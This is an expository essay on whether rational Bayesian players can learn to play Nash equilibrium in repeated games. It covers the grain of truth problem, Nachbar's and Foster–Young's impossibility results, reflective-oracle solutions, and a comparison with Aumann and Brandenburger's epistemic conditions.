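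In a repeated game, the players play the same game, called the stage game, in every round without end, and everyone sees all the actions in each round. A strategy gives the probability of each action after every possible history of play. A payoff in the next round counts δ times as much as the same payoff now, where the discount factor δ is at least 0 and below 1. Impatient players have a δ close to 0.

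### Kalai and Lehrer's theorem

*Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) proves the best-known positive result. Each player starts with a prior over the others' strategies, updates it by Bayes' rule, and follows a strategy that maximises expected discounted payoff. Players know their own payoffs but needn't know anyone else's. The theorem also requires each player's beliefs to give positive probability to every event that has positive probability under the players' actual strategies. Under these assumptions, the players learn to predict future play, and play eventually comes close to that of a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

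The simplest way to meet the requirement is for each player's prior to contain a grain of truth, meaning it gives positive probability to the strategies the opponents actually follow. Suppose Row gives probability 0.98 to Column tossing a fair coin every round, 0.01 to Column always showing heads, and 0.01 to Column always showing tails. If Column always shows heads, ten rounds raise Row's probability for "always heads" from 0.01 to about 0.91.

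More generally, if Row's prior gives weight *w* to Column's true strategy, Row's probability for any sequence of Column's actions is at least *w* times its true probability. Each bad forecast tends to lower the ratio of Row's probability to the true one, but the ratio can't fall below *w*, so Row can't keep making bad forecasts forever.

Accurate forecasts don't immediately give an equilibrium, because players can still be wrong about what would happen after histories that never occur. Kalai and Lehrer therefore change the strategies after those histories to match the players' beliefs. This leaves actual play almost the same, and the new strategies form an equilibrium.

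Priors that contain a grain of truth are hard to find when everyone is optimising. Nachbar (1996), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, considers ordinary matching pennies between players who each expect the other to use one of the three strategies above. Once Row sees Column show heads, Row rules out "always tails", and Row's best plan is to show heads from then on. Likewise, Column's best plan is to keep showing the opposite of whichever side Row showed first.

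If both show heads in the first round, Row will show heads forever and Column will switch to tails for good. After seeing Column show both heads and tails, Row concludes that Column is tossing a fair coin, and keeps believing this while losing every round. Each player considered three simple strategies, but the best response to such beliefs is a fourth, which reacts to the opponent's first move.

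The grain of truth problem is therefore to find a large class of strategies that contains best responses to beliefs about that same class. A single equilibrium solves the problem but leaves the players nothing to learn. The class of all strategies is too large, because every method of prediction fails against some strategy. For example, Column could show heads whenever the method gives heads a probability of at most 1/2, and tails otherwise. The method's forecast would then be wrong by at least 1/2 in every round.

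### A small class that works

Kalai and Lehrer found a small solution for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Leike and colleagues present it with the following payoffs.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3/4, 3/4 | 0, 1 |
| **Row defects** | 1, 0 | 1/4, 1/4 |

The class consists of "grim trigger" strategies, which cooperate until the opponent defects and then defect forever. All but one of them also switch to permanent defection at a set round if the opponent hasn't defected by then.

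Suppose Row is sure that Column's strategy belongs to this class. Once either player has defected, Row expects Column to defect forever, so Row should do the same. Row then only has to choose when, if ever, to defect first, and every such choice gives a grim trigger strategy. Row's best response is therefore in the class, whatever Row's prior over the class.

The prior does affect when a player starts defecting. Cooperating for one more round before defecting lowers Row's payoff by 1/4 in the current round, whatever Column does. It raises Row's payoff by 3/4 in the next round if Column cooperates in both rounds, and otherwise has no effect on that round's payoff. The delay is worthwhile if Row believes Column will cooperate in both rounds with probability above 1/(3δ), or about 37 per cent when δ is 0.9. Two optimising players will either cooperate forever or, after some round, both defect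 forever.

Leike and colleagues point out that the result fails if tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last action, is added to the class. A player who has defected against an opponent who may be playing tit-for-tat might want to cooperate once to find out whether the opponent will forgive. No strategy in the enlarged class does this after being the first to defect.

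### Nachbar's impossibility theorem

Nachbar showed that this kind of failure is very common. An initial version of the theorem appeared in 1997. The more general version in Nachbar (2003), *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, which reached its final form in 2005, concerns two players and a set of strategies for each. It shows that in many games no beliefs can satisfy the following conditions together:

- **Learnability.** If both players use strategies from these sets, their forecasts become accurate, except perhaps in a vanishing share of rounds.
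- **Consistency.** For any ε above 0, each player's set contains a strategy that remains within ε of optimal, given the player's beliefs, after every history the player thinks possible.
- **Purity.** For every strategy in a set, there is a deterministic strategy in the same set that takes only actions to which the original gives more than some fixed probability.
- **Relabelling.** For any deterministic strategy in one player's set, the other player's set contains one that follows the same pattern with the actions relabelled in any way we choose, at least in almost every round when the two meet.

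Relabelling gives each strategy what Nachbar calls an "evil twin". In uneven matching pennies, the evil twin of a deterministic strategy for Row always shows the opposite side of the coin from Row's strategy. Learnability requires that Row would come to predict the twin if Column followed it. Row would then expect nothing from continuing with the strategy, but at least 1/3 per round from responding to the forecasts. A strategy that Row would foreseeably abandon in a situation Row considers possible is not optimal, so no deterministic strategy in Row's set is a best response.

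Randomising doesn't help, because if a random strategy is optimal, so is every deterministic strategy that takes only actions the random one might take. By purity, the set contains such a deterministic strategy, and we have just seen that it isn't optimal. Nachbar extends the argument to strategies that are only approximately optimal, which is why purity requires a fixed minimum probability.

The theorem applies to sufficiently impatient players if neither has a weakly dominant action, meaning one that is at least as good as the player's other actions whatever the opponent does. It applies to players of any patience if what each player can guarantee with a definite action is less than what they can get against the opponent's most damaging mixed strategy. For Row, these amounts are 0 and 1/3 in uneven matching pennies, and 0 and 2/3 in the coordination game. In Chicken both are 2, so only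 the result for impatient players applies. The theorem doesn't apply to the Prisoner's Dilemma, because defecting is dominant in the stage game.

Purity and relabelling hold for most sets defined by limiting the complexity of strategies. Nachbar's examples include strategies that remember only the last few rounds and strategies that computer programs can follow, with or without coin tosses. In each case, if the players can learn to predict every strategy in the sets, their best responses are more complicated than anything they expect from each other.

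When two players learn matching pennies by fictitious play, a classic learning model, each assumes that the other shows heads with a fixed but unknown probability and estimates it from past rounds. This assumption is wrong, because each player shows whichever side is best given their current estimate. The estimates still converge to the equilibrium probabilities, so the players' beliefs about the next round approach equilibrium even though they never learn to predict each other. In some larger games, the estimates cycle in a pattern that an observer could easily spot but the players never notice.

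The theorem shows that caution and optimisation alone can't guarantee that players will learn, though they still might. For learning to succeed, the players' priors must already exclude some strategies that seem as reasonable as those they include. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, replies that learnability is too strong a requirement, because play can converge to equilibrium without players learning to predict every strategy in the sets. They need to learn to predict only optimal play. With this weaker requirement, Norman finds that learning is possible in an important class of games that includes coordination games.

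### Why private payoffs can make learning impossible

Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, reached another negative result without restricting the players' priors. They assumed instead that players don't know each other's exact payoffs.

Suppose Row's payoff for matching tails in uneven matching pennies is a number *t*, drawn at random once, before the first round, from between 0.45 and 0.55. Each exact value has probability zero, and only Row learns *t*. If Row considers only the current round, heads and tails are equally good for Row only when the probability *q* Row gives to Column showing heads equals *t*/(1 + *t*).

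Row's forecast depends on Row's prior and on the history of play. It can't depend directly on *t*, because Column can't see Row's payoff, so that payoff isn't evidence about Column. There are only countably many finite histories, so Row's forecasts can equal *t*/(1 + *t*) for at most countably many values of *t*, and the chance of picking one of those values is zero. Row will therefore almost certainly never be indifferent, and will show a definite side in every round.

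If Column predicted the other player's choice accurately, Column would also show a definite side. But no pair of definite actions is stable in matching pennies, so in every round at least one player must make a bad forecast.

The full theorem starts with a two-player zero-sum game in which every equilibrium gives every action positive probability, and adds small random amounts to all the payoffs. The players are perfectly rational, may have any discount factors below 1, and learn only from observed actions. If the random amounts are small enough, then for almost all of the resulting payoffs it is certain that at least one player never learns to predict the other and that play fails to approach equilibrium.

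The proof is longer for patient players, who might accept a lower payoff now for the sake of later rounds. Foster and Young show that if both players predicted well, there would be arbitrarily long stretches in which both randomised. A player would then have to be indifferent between repeating one action throughout such a stretch and repeating the other. Increasing one component of the player's payoffs always shifts this comparison in the same direction, so at most one value of that component makes the player indifferent, and that value again has probability zero.

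Foster and Young count a forecast as good only if it is close to what the particular opponent intends to do. Theorem A is less demanding, because Row's belief that Column shows heads with probability 1/3 can be part of an equilibrium even when Column has already decided to show heads. Foster and Young note an earlier result by James Jordan, in which players draw the best possible conclusions from past play and their expectations approach equilibrium, but are wrong about almost every individual opponent. Foster and Young's theorem is therefore a stronger objection to the claim that players can learn what an opponent will do than to the claim that they can learn equilibrium beliefs.

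### A large class based on a reflective oracle

In 2016, Leike and colleagues proposed a much larger class, which consists of every strategy that some program can follow with the help of one fixed reflective oracle. It includes all the strategies that ordinary programs can follow, with or without coin tosses. Wyeth and colleagues later completed the proof for the problem that Kalai and Lehrer had posed.

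We already have two of the theorems we need from the earlier results for games with many rounds. The class contains a best response to any opponents in it (Theorem 18) and an equilibrium (Theorem 19). But in that equilibrium the players already know each other's strategies. To model learning, we also need a prior that covers the whole class and is simple enough for a program with the oracle to use.

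Theorem 20 constructs a strategy ζ in the class that is "dominant" in the sense used by Wyeth and colleagues. For every other strategy π in the class, there is a positive number *c* such that ζ gives every sequence of actions at least *c* times the probability that π gives it. This is unrelated to whether ζ is the best strategy to play. A player who uses ζ to forecast an opponent has a grain of truth about every strategy in the class.

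The natural candidate for ζ is a weighted average of all the strategies in the class. The average can include every program, because a reflective oracle fills in the missing outputs of programs that run forever. If the weights add up to 1 and a program can calculate them, the average is also in the class.

Many theories of ideal prediction use weights that favour shorter programs, and a program can only approximate these from below. For such weights *w*(π), Wyeth and colleagues define a program *Q* that refers to itself. After a history *h*, it takes action *a* with probability

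Σ *w*(π) × π(*h*) × π(*a* | *h*) / ζ(*h*),

where the sum covers all strategies π in the class, π(*h*) is the probability that π gives to its own past actions in *h*, and ζ is *Q* after the oracle has filled in any missing probability. *Q* finds ζ(*h*) by asking the oracle about itself, without running itself. Since filling in can only raise probabilities, multiplying by ζ(*h*) gives

ζ(*ha*) ≥ Σ *w*(π) × π(*ha*),

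where *ha* is the history *h* followed by *a*. So ζ gives every sequence at least *w*(π) times the probability that π gives it.

### Why the contrarian no longer wins

The contrarian strategy seemed to defeat every prediction method. A program can try to follow it against ζ by querying the oracle on whether ζ gives heads a probability above 1/2, then showing the less likely side. This program is in the class, so ζ must learn to predict it.

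Whenever the forecast isn't exactly 1/2, the program shows a side to which ζ gave a probability below 1/2. If *c* is one in a million for this strategy, this happens in fewer than 20 rounds on average, because halving a number 20 times makes it more than a million times smaller. In all other rounds, the forecast must be exactly 1/2, so the oracle can answer at random, and the program then shows a random side.

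A true contrarian, which always showed heads when the forecast was exactly 1/2, would still defeat ζ. But no program in the class can follow that strategy, because the oracle's answers are never enough to prove that two numbers are equal.

### Convergence in known repeated games

Theorem 21 combines these results. If every player uses ζ as their belief about each opponent and follows a best response from the class, then the players' behaviour satisfies Kalai and Lehrer's condition in any repeated game whose payoffs a program can calculate. For any ε above 0, there will almost certainly be a time after which play closely resembles that of an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than ε by changing strategy. In ordinary matching pennies with very impatient players, each player eventually shows heads about half the time.

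Wyeth and colleagues consider this surprising because the players have no reason to randomise. Every Bayesian player has a deterministic best response, since a player who is indifferent between actions can choose whichever comes first on a list. But to follow that rule, a program must recognise when two actions are exactly equally good. Programs with a reflective oracle can't always do this, so the deterministic best response may not be in the class.

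Random play emerges in uneven matching pennies if both players consider only the current round. Both forecasts become accurate, and late in the game, any forecasts other than the equilibrium ones would lead to the same contradiction that ruled out other equilibria in the one-shot game. So after a finite number of rounds, the players always hold the equilibrium beliefs, with Row's forecast of heads exactly 1/3 and Column's exactly 1/2. The oracle's random answers make their behaviour match those beliefs.

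Leike and colleagues originally proved a different result. Their paper suggested that reflective oracles could satisfy Kalai and Lehrer's conditions, but it didn't construct the necessary class of strategies or give a proof. It also stated that all players must know that the others are Bayesian. Wyeth and colleagues, who include two of the earlier paper's three authors, show that this is unnecessary. Row only needs a prior that covers Column's strategy, and doesn't have to think that Column is optimising or know what Column wants.

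The theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium the players will approach. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with patient players, for example, permanent cooperation and permanent defection can both be equilibrium outcomes, and which one the players approach can depend on their priors.

### How the class avoids the impossibility theorems

The class satisfies Nachbar's learnability, consistency and relabelling conditions, but not purity. To show that purity fails, Wyeth and colleagues number all the programs and define a strategy that, in round *t*, uses the oracle to find which action program *t* is more likely to take, then takes the other one. If program *t* is deterministic, the strategy therefore has probability 0 of taking the same action as program *t* in round *t*. Every deterministic program has a number, so no deterministic program takes only actions that the strategy might take.

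Nachbar justified purity by arguing that randomising makes a strategy more complicated. That is plausible for ordinary programs. If such a program is certain to stop and chooses between heads and tails, we can calculate its probability of heads to within 0.1 and always show the side that seems more likely. This gives a deterministic program that only takes actions the original takes with probability at least 0.4. With a reflective oracle, the calculation can give different results on different runs when the probability is close to 1/2, so removing the randomness would take more computing power than the strategy uses.

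Foster and Young's theorem doesn't apply to the games in Theorem 21, because it concerns payoffs drawn at random from a continuous range, and Theorem 21 requires payoffs that a program can calculate. Programs can calculate only countably many numbers, so a random draw from a continuous range will almost certainly produce a number that no program can calculate.

Wyeth and colleagues add that Foster and Young's argument fails in their setting for a deeper reason. The oracle determines how to complete programs that don't always stop, and those programs contribute to ζ. This gives the oracle enough influence over the forecasts to make two actions exactly equal in value. Uneven matching pennies has countably many histories and countably many payoffs *t* that a program can calculate, so every such *t* could have histories after which the forecast is exactly *t*/(1 + *t*). The argument about late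 rounds shows that this does happen when the players consider only the current round.

Whether this answer is satisfying depends on how seriously we take exact payoffs. Nobody could measure whether a person's payoff is a number that a program can calculate. But even the slightest change to a payoff would break a tie unless the forecasts changed to match it exactly, and it is hard to imagine human beliefs being that precise.

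### Learning the game as well as the opponents

Leike and colleagues' main result is about players who don't know the game. Each sees only their own actions, observations and rewards, and may not know at first that other players exist. For each player, the game and the opponents together form an unknown environment. Theorem 25 shows that if a program with the oracle can calculate the game's probabilities, and the opponents' strategies are in the class, then this environment belongs to a corresponding class of environments. A prior over those environments can therefore contain a grain of truth.

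A grain of truth is not enough here, because a Bayesian player may think experimenting is too dangerous. Suppose a player can get 1/2 every round by staying in a room, or leave through a door that locks behind them. They think there is a 90 per cent chance of getting 0 forever outside and a 10 per cent chance of getting 1 forever. Leaving has an expected payoff of only 1/10 per round, so the player stays and never learns what the payoff outside is, even if it is 1.

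Thompson sampling, which the statistician William Thompson introduced in 1933, leads to more experimentation. The player picks one possible environment at random, according to their current probabilities, and acts for a while as if it were real. They then update their probabilities and pick again. In the example, each pick gives the player a one in ten chance of going through the door, so they will eventually do so.

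The player follows each choice until later payoffs account for only a small fraction of the total discounted weight, which takes longer for a more patient player. With a discount factor of 0.9, this fraction falls below a half after 7 rounds and below a hundredth after 44. The required fraction shrinks towards zero over time, so the player follows later choices for longer.

Theorem 26 shows that a program with the oracle can carry out Thompson sampling if it can calculate the prior weights and they add up to 1. Thompson sampling is known to be asymptotically optimal, meaning the expected gap between what the player will get and the best they could still get shrinks to zero. By Theorem 24, if all players use asymptotically optimal strategies from the class, the probability that each is playing within ε of a best response approaches 1. Theorem 27 shows that, with a limit-computable oracle,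 the strategies are limit-computable too, and the same strategies work in every game that a program can simulate.

Asymptotic optimality compares a player's expected payoff only with the best the player could still achieve. If the payoff outside the room is really 0, a player who leaves will get nothing forever, but their behaviour still counts as optimal because no better action remains. A Thompson sampler also randomises deliberately and doesn't maximise expected payoff. Theorem 21 is therefore more relevant to how equilibrium probabilities can arise among players who have no wish to randomise.

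### Why would the players share an oracle?

Both convergence results assume that all players use the same reflective oracle. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical and say it is "hard to see how" it could be justified for people. With a different oracle, Column might follow a strategy that no program with Row's oracle could follow, and Row's prior might then contain no grain of truth. Row could still learn to predict an opponent who used no oracle, because the class includes every strategy an ordinary program can follow.

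In partial defence, Wyeth and colleagues argue that people have roughly similar computing power and that their reasoning about each other has to stop somewhere. A reflective oracle is one possible model of how it stops, and limit-computability makes the model at least "distantly plausible". More speculatively, they suggest that members of a common culture, or cooperating parts of a single mind, might share something like an oracle. But it is unclear how a common culture could settle every tie in the reasoning of people who have never met, as a shared oracle does.

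The assumption is easier to accept when an agent predicts itself, because one agent uses one oracle to reason about both itself and its surroundings, so there is nothing to coordinate. Self-AIXI, a theoretical agent from 2023, chooses each action by predicting what it will do later instead of planning all its future actions. The argument that it learns to act optimally required its own strategy to be among those it considered possible, but nobody had constructed a suitable class. Wyeth and colleagues show that the reflective-oracle class works.

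*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* develops self-prediction for groups of agents that learn at the same time. Each agent's environment keeps changing because the others are learning, so an agent has to predict how they will change as well as what they do now. The paper proves that ideal agents of this kind can form consistent predictions of one another even when they start from a prior over all programs.

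## How do the two approaches compare?

Aumann and Brandenburger's players take definite actions and are unsure about each other. Players who consult a reflective oracle act on answers that are sometimes random. We can still translate each description into the other. The translation combines theorems from both papers, though neither states it. It makes each approach's assumptions easier to see.

### From an oracle to beliefs

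If every player in a game has two actions and chooses between them by asking a reflective oracle one question, we can build a belief system by giving each player one type for each possible answer. Each type takes the action that its answer indicates and has the payoffs of the game. The prior probability of a state is the product of the probabilities of the answers in it.

In uneven matching pennies, the oracle reproduces the earlier four-state example exactly. It tells Row to show heads with probability 1/2 and Column to show heads with probability 1/3, so the prior probability that both show heads is 1/6.

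This belief system meets the conditions of Theorem B, the result for three or more players. It has a common prior by construction. Because separate calls to the oracle are independent, a player learns nothing about the others' answers from its own, so all of that player's types have the same conjecture. They also have the same payoffs, so both the game and the conjectures are common knowledge. Every type is rational, because a reflective oracle never returns the worse of two actions.

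If chance events also affect the outcome, we can use each player's average payoff from each combination of actions. Aumann and Brandenburger allow for this, suggesting that we treat a payoff as what the player expects from the actions, which may differ from what the player gets.

The construction is almost the same as the one they use to show that every equilibrium can satisfy their conditions, but the oracle's answers replace the players' imaginary coin tosses.

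The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the stage before anyone has decided from the stage when players have decided but don't know each other's choices, and 1/2 means something different at each. Before the oracle answers, it is the chance that Row's program will show heads. Afterwards Row has a definite side, and 1/2 is the probability Column gives to that side being heads.

A belief system only describes players from the outside, so we can attribute beliefs to Row's program even though it makes one query and never calculates a probability. The program doesn't have to store the number 1/3.

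### Reflectivity and common knowledge of rationality

We can build a belief system in the same way from a non-reflective oracle. The game and the conjectures are still common knowledge, but some types may be irrational. Every player considers all of the others' types possible, so rationality is common knowledge only if every type is rational. Every type is rational exactly when the conjectures form a Nash equilibrium, which by Theorem 4.1 of Fallenstein and colleagues happens exactly when the oracle is reflective on the players' queries.

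In these belief systems, reflectivity amounts to common knowledge of rationality. For two players, this reproduces the equivalence Brandenburger and Dekel found in 1989.

Suppose, for example, that an oracle always tells Row to show heads and tells Column to show heads half the time. Column should then always show tails, so the oracle is not reflective. It translates into the earlier example in which Row has one type and thinks Column may be irrational. The irrational type of Column is the one that follows the oracle's answer of heads.

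### From beliefs to an oracle

Suppose the players' beliefs satisfy the conditions of Theorem A or Theorem B in a game with two actions per player and rational payoffs. Their conjectures then form a Nash equilibrium. Every equilibrium of such a game comes from some reflective oracle, by Theorem 4.1 and Theorem 2.1(ii), the existence theorem that lets us fix some answers in advance. For this equilibrium, the oracle answers each player's query with the probabilities that the other players' conjectures assign to that player's actions.

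With three or more players, equilibrium probabilities can be irrational even if all the payoffs are rational. The oracle can handle this because it may answer with any probability, and some machines require an irrational one. Suppose a machine asks the oracle twice whether its own output will be 1 with probability above 1/2, and outputs 0 only if both answers are 1. If the oracle answers 1 with probability *x*, the machine outputs 1 with probability 1 − *x*². By the same argument as for the liar, this must equal 1/2, so *x* is 1/√2, or about 0.71.

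Converting a belief system into an oracle and back doesn't always recover the original beliefs. For example, the car buyer may know what the salesman expects of her without his knowing that she knows. After converting there and back, the players' conjectures are common knowledge. Oracles have no counterpart to Theorem A's weaker requirement.

We can't recover an oracle from a belief system for one game, because the belief system records only the answers that matter in that game. Two oracles can give the same answers about Row and Column, and therefore the same belief system, but different answers about the truth-teller, the machine that outputs whatever the oracle predicts it will output.

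### The assumptions side by side

| | Aumann and Brandenburger | Fallenstein and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| **Where the probabilities are** | In the players' beliefs about each other | In the oracle's answers |
| **Why players agree about a third player** | A common prior and common knowledge of conjectures | One oracle that they all share |
| **Independence of the opponents' actions** | A conclusion of Theorem B | Part of the definition of the oracle |
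| **What players must have right** | The game, and each other's rationality and conjectures | The code of the game and of the other players |
| **Form of the main result** | Sufficient conditions | An equivalence, for players with two actions |
| **Existence of an equilibrium** | Outside the theorems | A consequence of the existence of reflective oracles |
| **List of players** | Necessary from the start | Unnecessary for a single player's decision |
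| **Payoffs** | Any real numbers | Rational numbers |

Theorem A does not need players' beliefs to agree, because with two players only Row has beliefs about Column. Two oracle players still need to share an oracle, because it also lets each predict the other. Theorem A relies instead on each player knowing the other's conjecture.

With more than two players, the oracle result most resembles Aumann and Brandenburger's remark that one can simply assume agreement and independence. A shared oracle provides both, because everyone who asks about Colin's program gets answers based on the same probability, and separate calls are independent by definition. This gives a mechanism for the two assumptions but, unlike Theorem B, doesn't derive them from anything the players know.

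The reflective-oracle approach also cannot represent Matt's suspicion that Rowena and Colin had the same teacher. Matt's comparison machine runs their two programs separately, so their coins match half the time and Matt chooses E. Representing a correlation between their choices would require oracles with correlated answers.

Theorem 4.1 assumes that each comparison machine contains the programs the other players really use. This assumption takes the place of knowing the game and the other player's beliefs. Without it, players can share a reflective oracle, get only correct answers from it, and still not be in equilibrium. Suppose Row's comparison machine contains a program that always shows tails, which Row mistakes for Column's. The oracle correctly answers that tails is better against that program, so Row shows tails. Column's machine contains Row's true program, so Column shows heads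 and Row gets nothing.

The difference in logical form is smaller than it looks, because Theorem B and the preliminary observation have equivalences like the one Aumann and Brandenburger mention for Theorem A.

The two approaches differ more over existence. Theorems A and B show what follows if players know certain things, but not that players could know them in every game. To show that, one starts from an equilibrium, which Nash's theorem supplies, and builds suitable beliefs around it. Fallenstein and colleagues first prove, without considering any game, that a reflective oracle exists, and then derive equilibria from it. Their proof relies on a more general version of the fixed-point theorem that Nash used, so it isn't an entirely new route to his theorem.

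### Do the players have to be listed in advance?

A belief system begins with a list of players and their actions. Fallenstein and colleagues criticise this feature of game theory because players are physical objects, no more fundamentally special than "rocks or clouds". In their approach, Row's comparison machine runs a program for the whole environment with Row's action changed. That program may contain other players, but Row doesn't need to know which parts of it are players.

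For example, suppose Row faces Column half the time, and otherwise faces a device that always shows tails. Row still asks which side has the higher expected payoff. If Column shows heads with probability *y*, Row expects *y*/2 from heads and (2 − *y*)/4 from tails. These are equal when *y* is 2/3. Column now shows heads twice as often as before, which offsets the device's tails, so Row still faces heads a third of the time.

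A belief system can describe this case too, if we list Column as a player and average Row's payoffs over the two possibilities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Harsanyi argued that all uncertainty about the structure of a game reduces to uncertainty about payoffs in this way. Theorem 4.1 also needs a list of players, because a Nash equilibrium assigns a strategy to each one, but the oracle approach removes the need for the players themselves to have such a list. This comes close to Stalnaker's view that other people's acts are ordinary facts about an uncertain world.

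### Is the oracle just a coin outside the players?

Row's and Column's programs contain no coin tosses, but the oracle in effect randomises for them. One could object that this is the old interpretation of mixed strategies with the oracle as the randomising device. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that several authors have reservations about players who delegate their choices to such a device, and a program that acts on a random answer delegates its choice in the same way.

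The oracle does solve one problem with the old interpretation, which didn't explain why anyone would choose the right proportions. If Column's program tossed its own coin, somebody would have to change the probability of heads from 1/3 to 1/2 when Row's prize for matching tails rose from 1/2 to 1. With an oracle, the program can keep querying which side is better for Column, and the probability that the answer is heads changes with Row's prize.

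The oracle needs randomness even in a world without games, where there is no opponent to keep secrets from. The liar machine shows that no oracle could predict every program correctly if all its answers were definite.

But none of this explains how an oracle would come to have the right probabilities. By Theorem 4.1, assuming that the oracle is reflective on the players' queries means assuming that the players are in equilibrium, so the objection is largely correct for a single game. The theory achieves more when we consider all games together. Reflectivity is a single condition on predictions about programs that does not refer to payoffs or best responses, and it produces an equilibrium in every game that such programs play.

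We could also interpret the oracle's randomness as ignorance. The oracle's answers could all be written in a list before the game, with a separate entry for every call anyone will make. Row's choice is then already settled, but Column can't discover it because Column's queries about Row use other entries. Nothing random happens during the game, and the probabilities describe only what the players can't find out. On this interpretation, the oracle approach is very close to Aumann and Brandenburger's.

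### Do known conjectures assume what they should explain?

Theorem A faces a similar objection. Equilibrium is puzzling because players who choose separately must have beliefs that fit together. The theorem assumes that Row and Column know each other's beliefs, which seems to be most of what needed explaining. The car-buyer example shows only that such knowledge is sometimes possible.

Suppose a published statistic leads Row to think Column equally likely to show heads or tails, and Column knows this. If Column also knows that Row is rational, Column will be certain that Row will show heads, and so will show tails. Once Row knows what Column believes and that Column is rational, Row can no longer assign a probability of 1/2 to Column showing heads. A probability of 1/3 is compatible with this much knowledge, but the theorem doesn't show how Row would get from 1/2 to 1/3.

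The oracle has the same limitation. The definition of reflectivity would rule out an oracle that answered Column's query with heads half the time, by almost the same calculation, but it doesn't include a process for correcting the answer. Both theories identify which predictions remain correct when everyone acts on them. Explaining how players might arrive at those predictions requires a theory of learning.

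Theorem A's assumption is more believable, because people sometimes know what others expect of them, as drivers do about which side of the road to use, whereas nobody has a reflective oracle. But Theorem A requires new knowledge for each game and each opponent, while one oracle would work for all of them.

### Which equilibrium do they reach?

When a game has several equilibria, neither approach explains which one the players reach. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Adam Brandenburger and Amanda Friedenberg's suggestion that a belief system reflects a context, such as a history or conventions, that leads players to rule out certain beliefs. That context would then explain which equilibrium they reach.

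For programs, the oracle's answers determine which equilibrium is played, and these answers need not follow any pattern. Suppose we copy both programs for the coordination game and add an unused line of code to each copy. The oracle treats questions about the copies as new queries, so Theorem 2.1(ii) allows a single reflective oracle to lead the original pair to the good equilibrium and the copies to the bad one. The oracle's answers therefore need not amount to a convention, since a convention would hardly depend on an unused line of code.

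The Prisoner's Dilemma is a harder case because its only equilibrium is for both players to defect, so they cannot do better by choosing a different equilibrium. In an online exchange soon after the first version of the theory appeared, its defender agreed that the players would defect, and added that this was not meant as a point in the theory's favour.

In a later discussion, one participant favoured reflective oracles because they make Nash equilibrium a consequence of maximising expected utility, without a special method for reasoning about other players. A sceptic replied that this had once seemed exciting, but that for the players to do better than mutual defection, the oracle would need aims of its own and would have to steer them towards outcomes good for both. The oracle would then be one more solution imposed on the players from above. The sceptic expected this research to produce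 many rival solutions and no single best one, and the other participant thought this quite likely.

### Cooperative oracles

Several researchers have tried to define an oracle of the kind the sceptic described. A cooperative oracle is a reflective oracle whose answers are, roughly, Pareto optimal, meaning that no other consistent set of answers would make one player better off without making another worse off.

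If the players still choose best responses, this requirement can select only among Nash equilibria. In the coordination game, it selects the equilibrium where both players get 2 instead of 1 or 2/3. It doesn't single out one equilibrium in Chicken, where the drivers get 7 and 2, 2 and 7, or 14/3 each, because switching from any of these equilibria to another makes one driver worse off. It changes nothing in the Prisoner's Dilemma, which has only one equilibrium.

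To get cooperation, the players need a different rule. Suppose each cooperates with the same probability as the other, which a program can do by using the oracle to estimate that probability. Any shared probability *p* from 0 to 1 is then consistent. In the version of the Prisoner's Dilemma where each player gets 3/4 if both cooperate and 1/4 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 1 while the other player gets 0, each player's expected payoff is 1/4 + *p*/2. This is highest when *p* = 1, so a cooperative oracle makes both players cooperate with certainty.

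The result depends on the payoffs. In Aumann's version, a lone defector gets 6, and each player's expected payoff is 1 + 4*p* − 3*p*², where *p* is the probability of cooperating. This peaks at 7/3 when *p* is 2/3, compared with 2 from certain cooperation, because the occasional 6 more than makes up for the occasional 0.

Copying is also fragile. If Row copies Column's probability of cooperating, and Column always cooperates with a probability 0.1 lower than Row's (or 0 if Row's is below 0.1), the only consistent outcome is for both to defect. The same happens if Column chooses best responses. Nobody has found a general rule that cooperates with similar players, exploits players who always cooperate, and gives opponents no reason to become more exploitative.

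Even the definition of Pareto optimality needs care. Suppose a jailer watches the Prisoner's Dilemma and wants the prisoners to do badly. Any improvement for the prisoners makes the jailer worse off, so every outcome is Pareto optimal if we count all three. The proposed solution is to track which programs depend on which. The jailer's payoff depends on what the prisoners do, but neither the prisoners' choices nor their payoffs depend on the jailer. The oracle can therefore look for improvements for the prisoners without considering the jailer.

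*Strategy nonconvexity induced by a choice of potential oracles* explains that the first existence proofs for cooperative oracles also differed from the usual proofs in their setting. The usual proofs find a fixed point among all potential oracles, whereas the early results on cooperation concerned only the players' strategies. A later proof covers oracles themselves and shows that some reflective oracle is optimal in the required sense for every self-contained group of finitely many players. In infinite chains of players who depend on one another, an oracle may be only a limit of optimal ones.

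### Can a model contain every possible belief?

Both approaches have to deal with players who reason about themselves by reasoning about others. The liar machine is an example of this problem for programs. *An Impossibility Theorem on Beliefs in Games* (Brandenburger and Keisler, 2006) proves the corresponding result for beliefs.

They distinguish between believing a statement and assuming it. A player believes a statement if it holds for every type of the opponent that the player thinks is possible. A player assumes a statement if the player also thinks that every type for which it holds is possible. An assumption is therefore the player's strongest belief, from which all their other beliefs about the opponent follow.

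The paradox concerns two players, Ann and Bob. Ann believes that Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong. If she does believe his assumption is wrong, then it is right, and she has no grounds to think it wrong. If she doesn't, then his assumption is false, and she should think it wrong.

A more exact version uses only what each player thinks about the other. Let *D* be the set of types for which Ann is sure that Bob has ruled out her type. Suppose that Ann has a type for which she is sure that Bob considers possible exactly the types in *D*. If her type is in *D*, she is sure that he considers it possible, but by the definition of *D* she is also sure that he has ruled it out. If her type is not in *D*, she is sure that he has ruled it out, which puts it in *D*. Both cases are contradictions, so Ann can't have such a type.

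Brandenburger and Keisler conclude that every model of this kind has gaps, meaning that at least one statement about the players' types holds for some type of one player but is never assumed by the other. Such a statement can be expressed using only "and", "or", "not", "every", "some" and the relation of considering a type possible.

The distinction between assuming and believing is essential, because Brandenburger and Keisler construct models in which, for every statement that could be true, some type believes it. The simplest construction gives each player infinitely many types and pairs every possible description of Bob with a type of Ann who is certain of it. The difficulty also disappears if only one player has to be able to assume everything.

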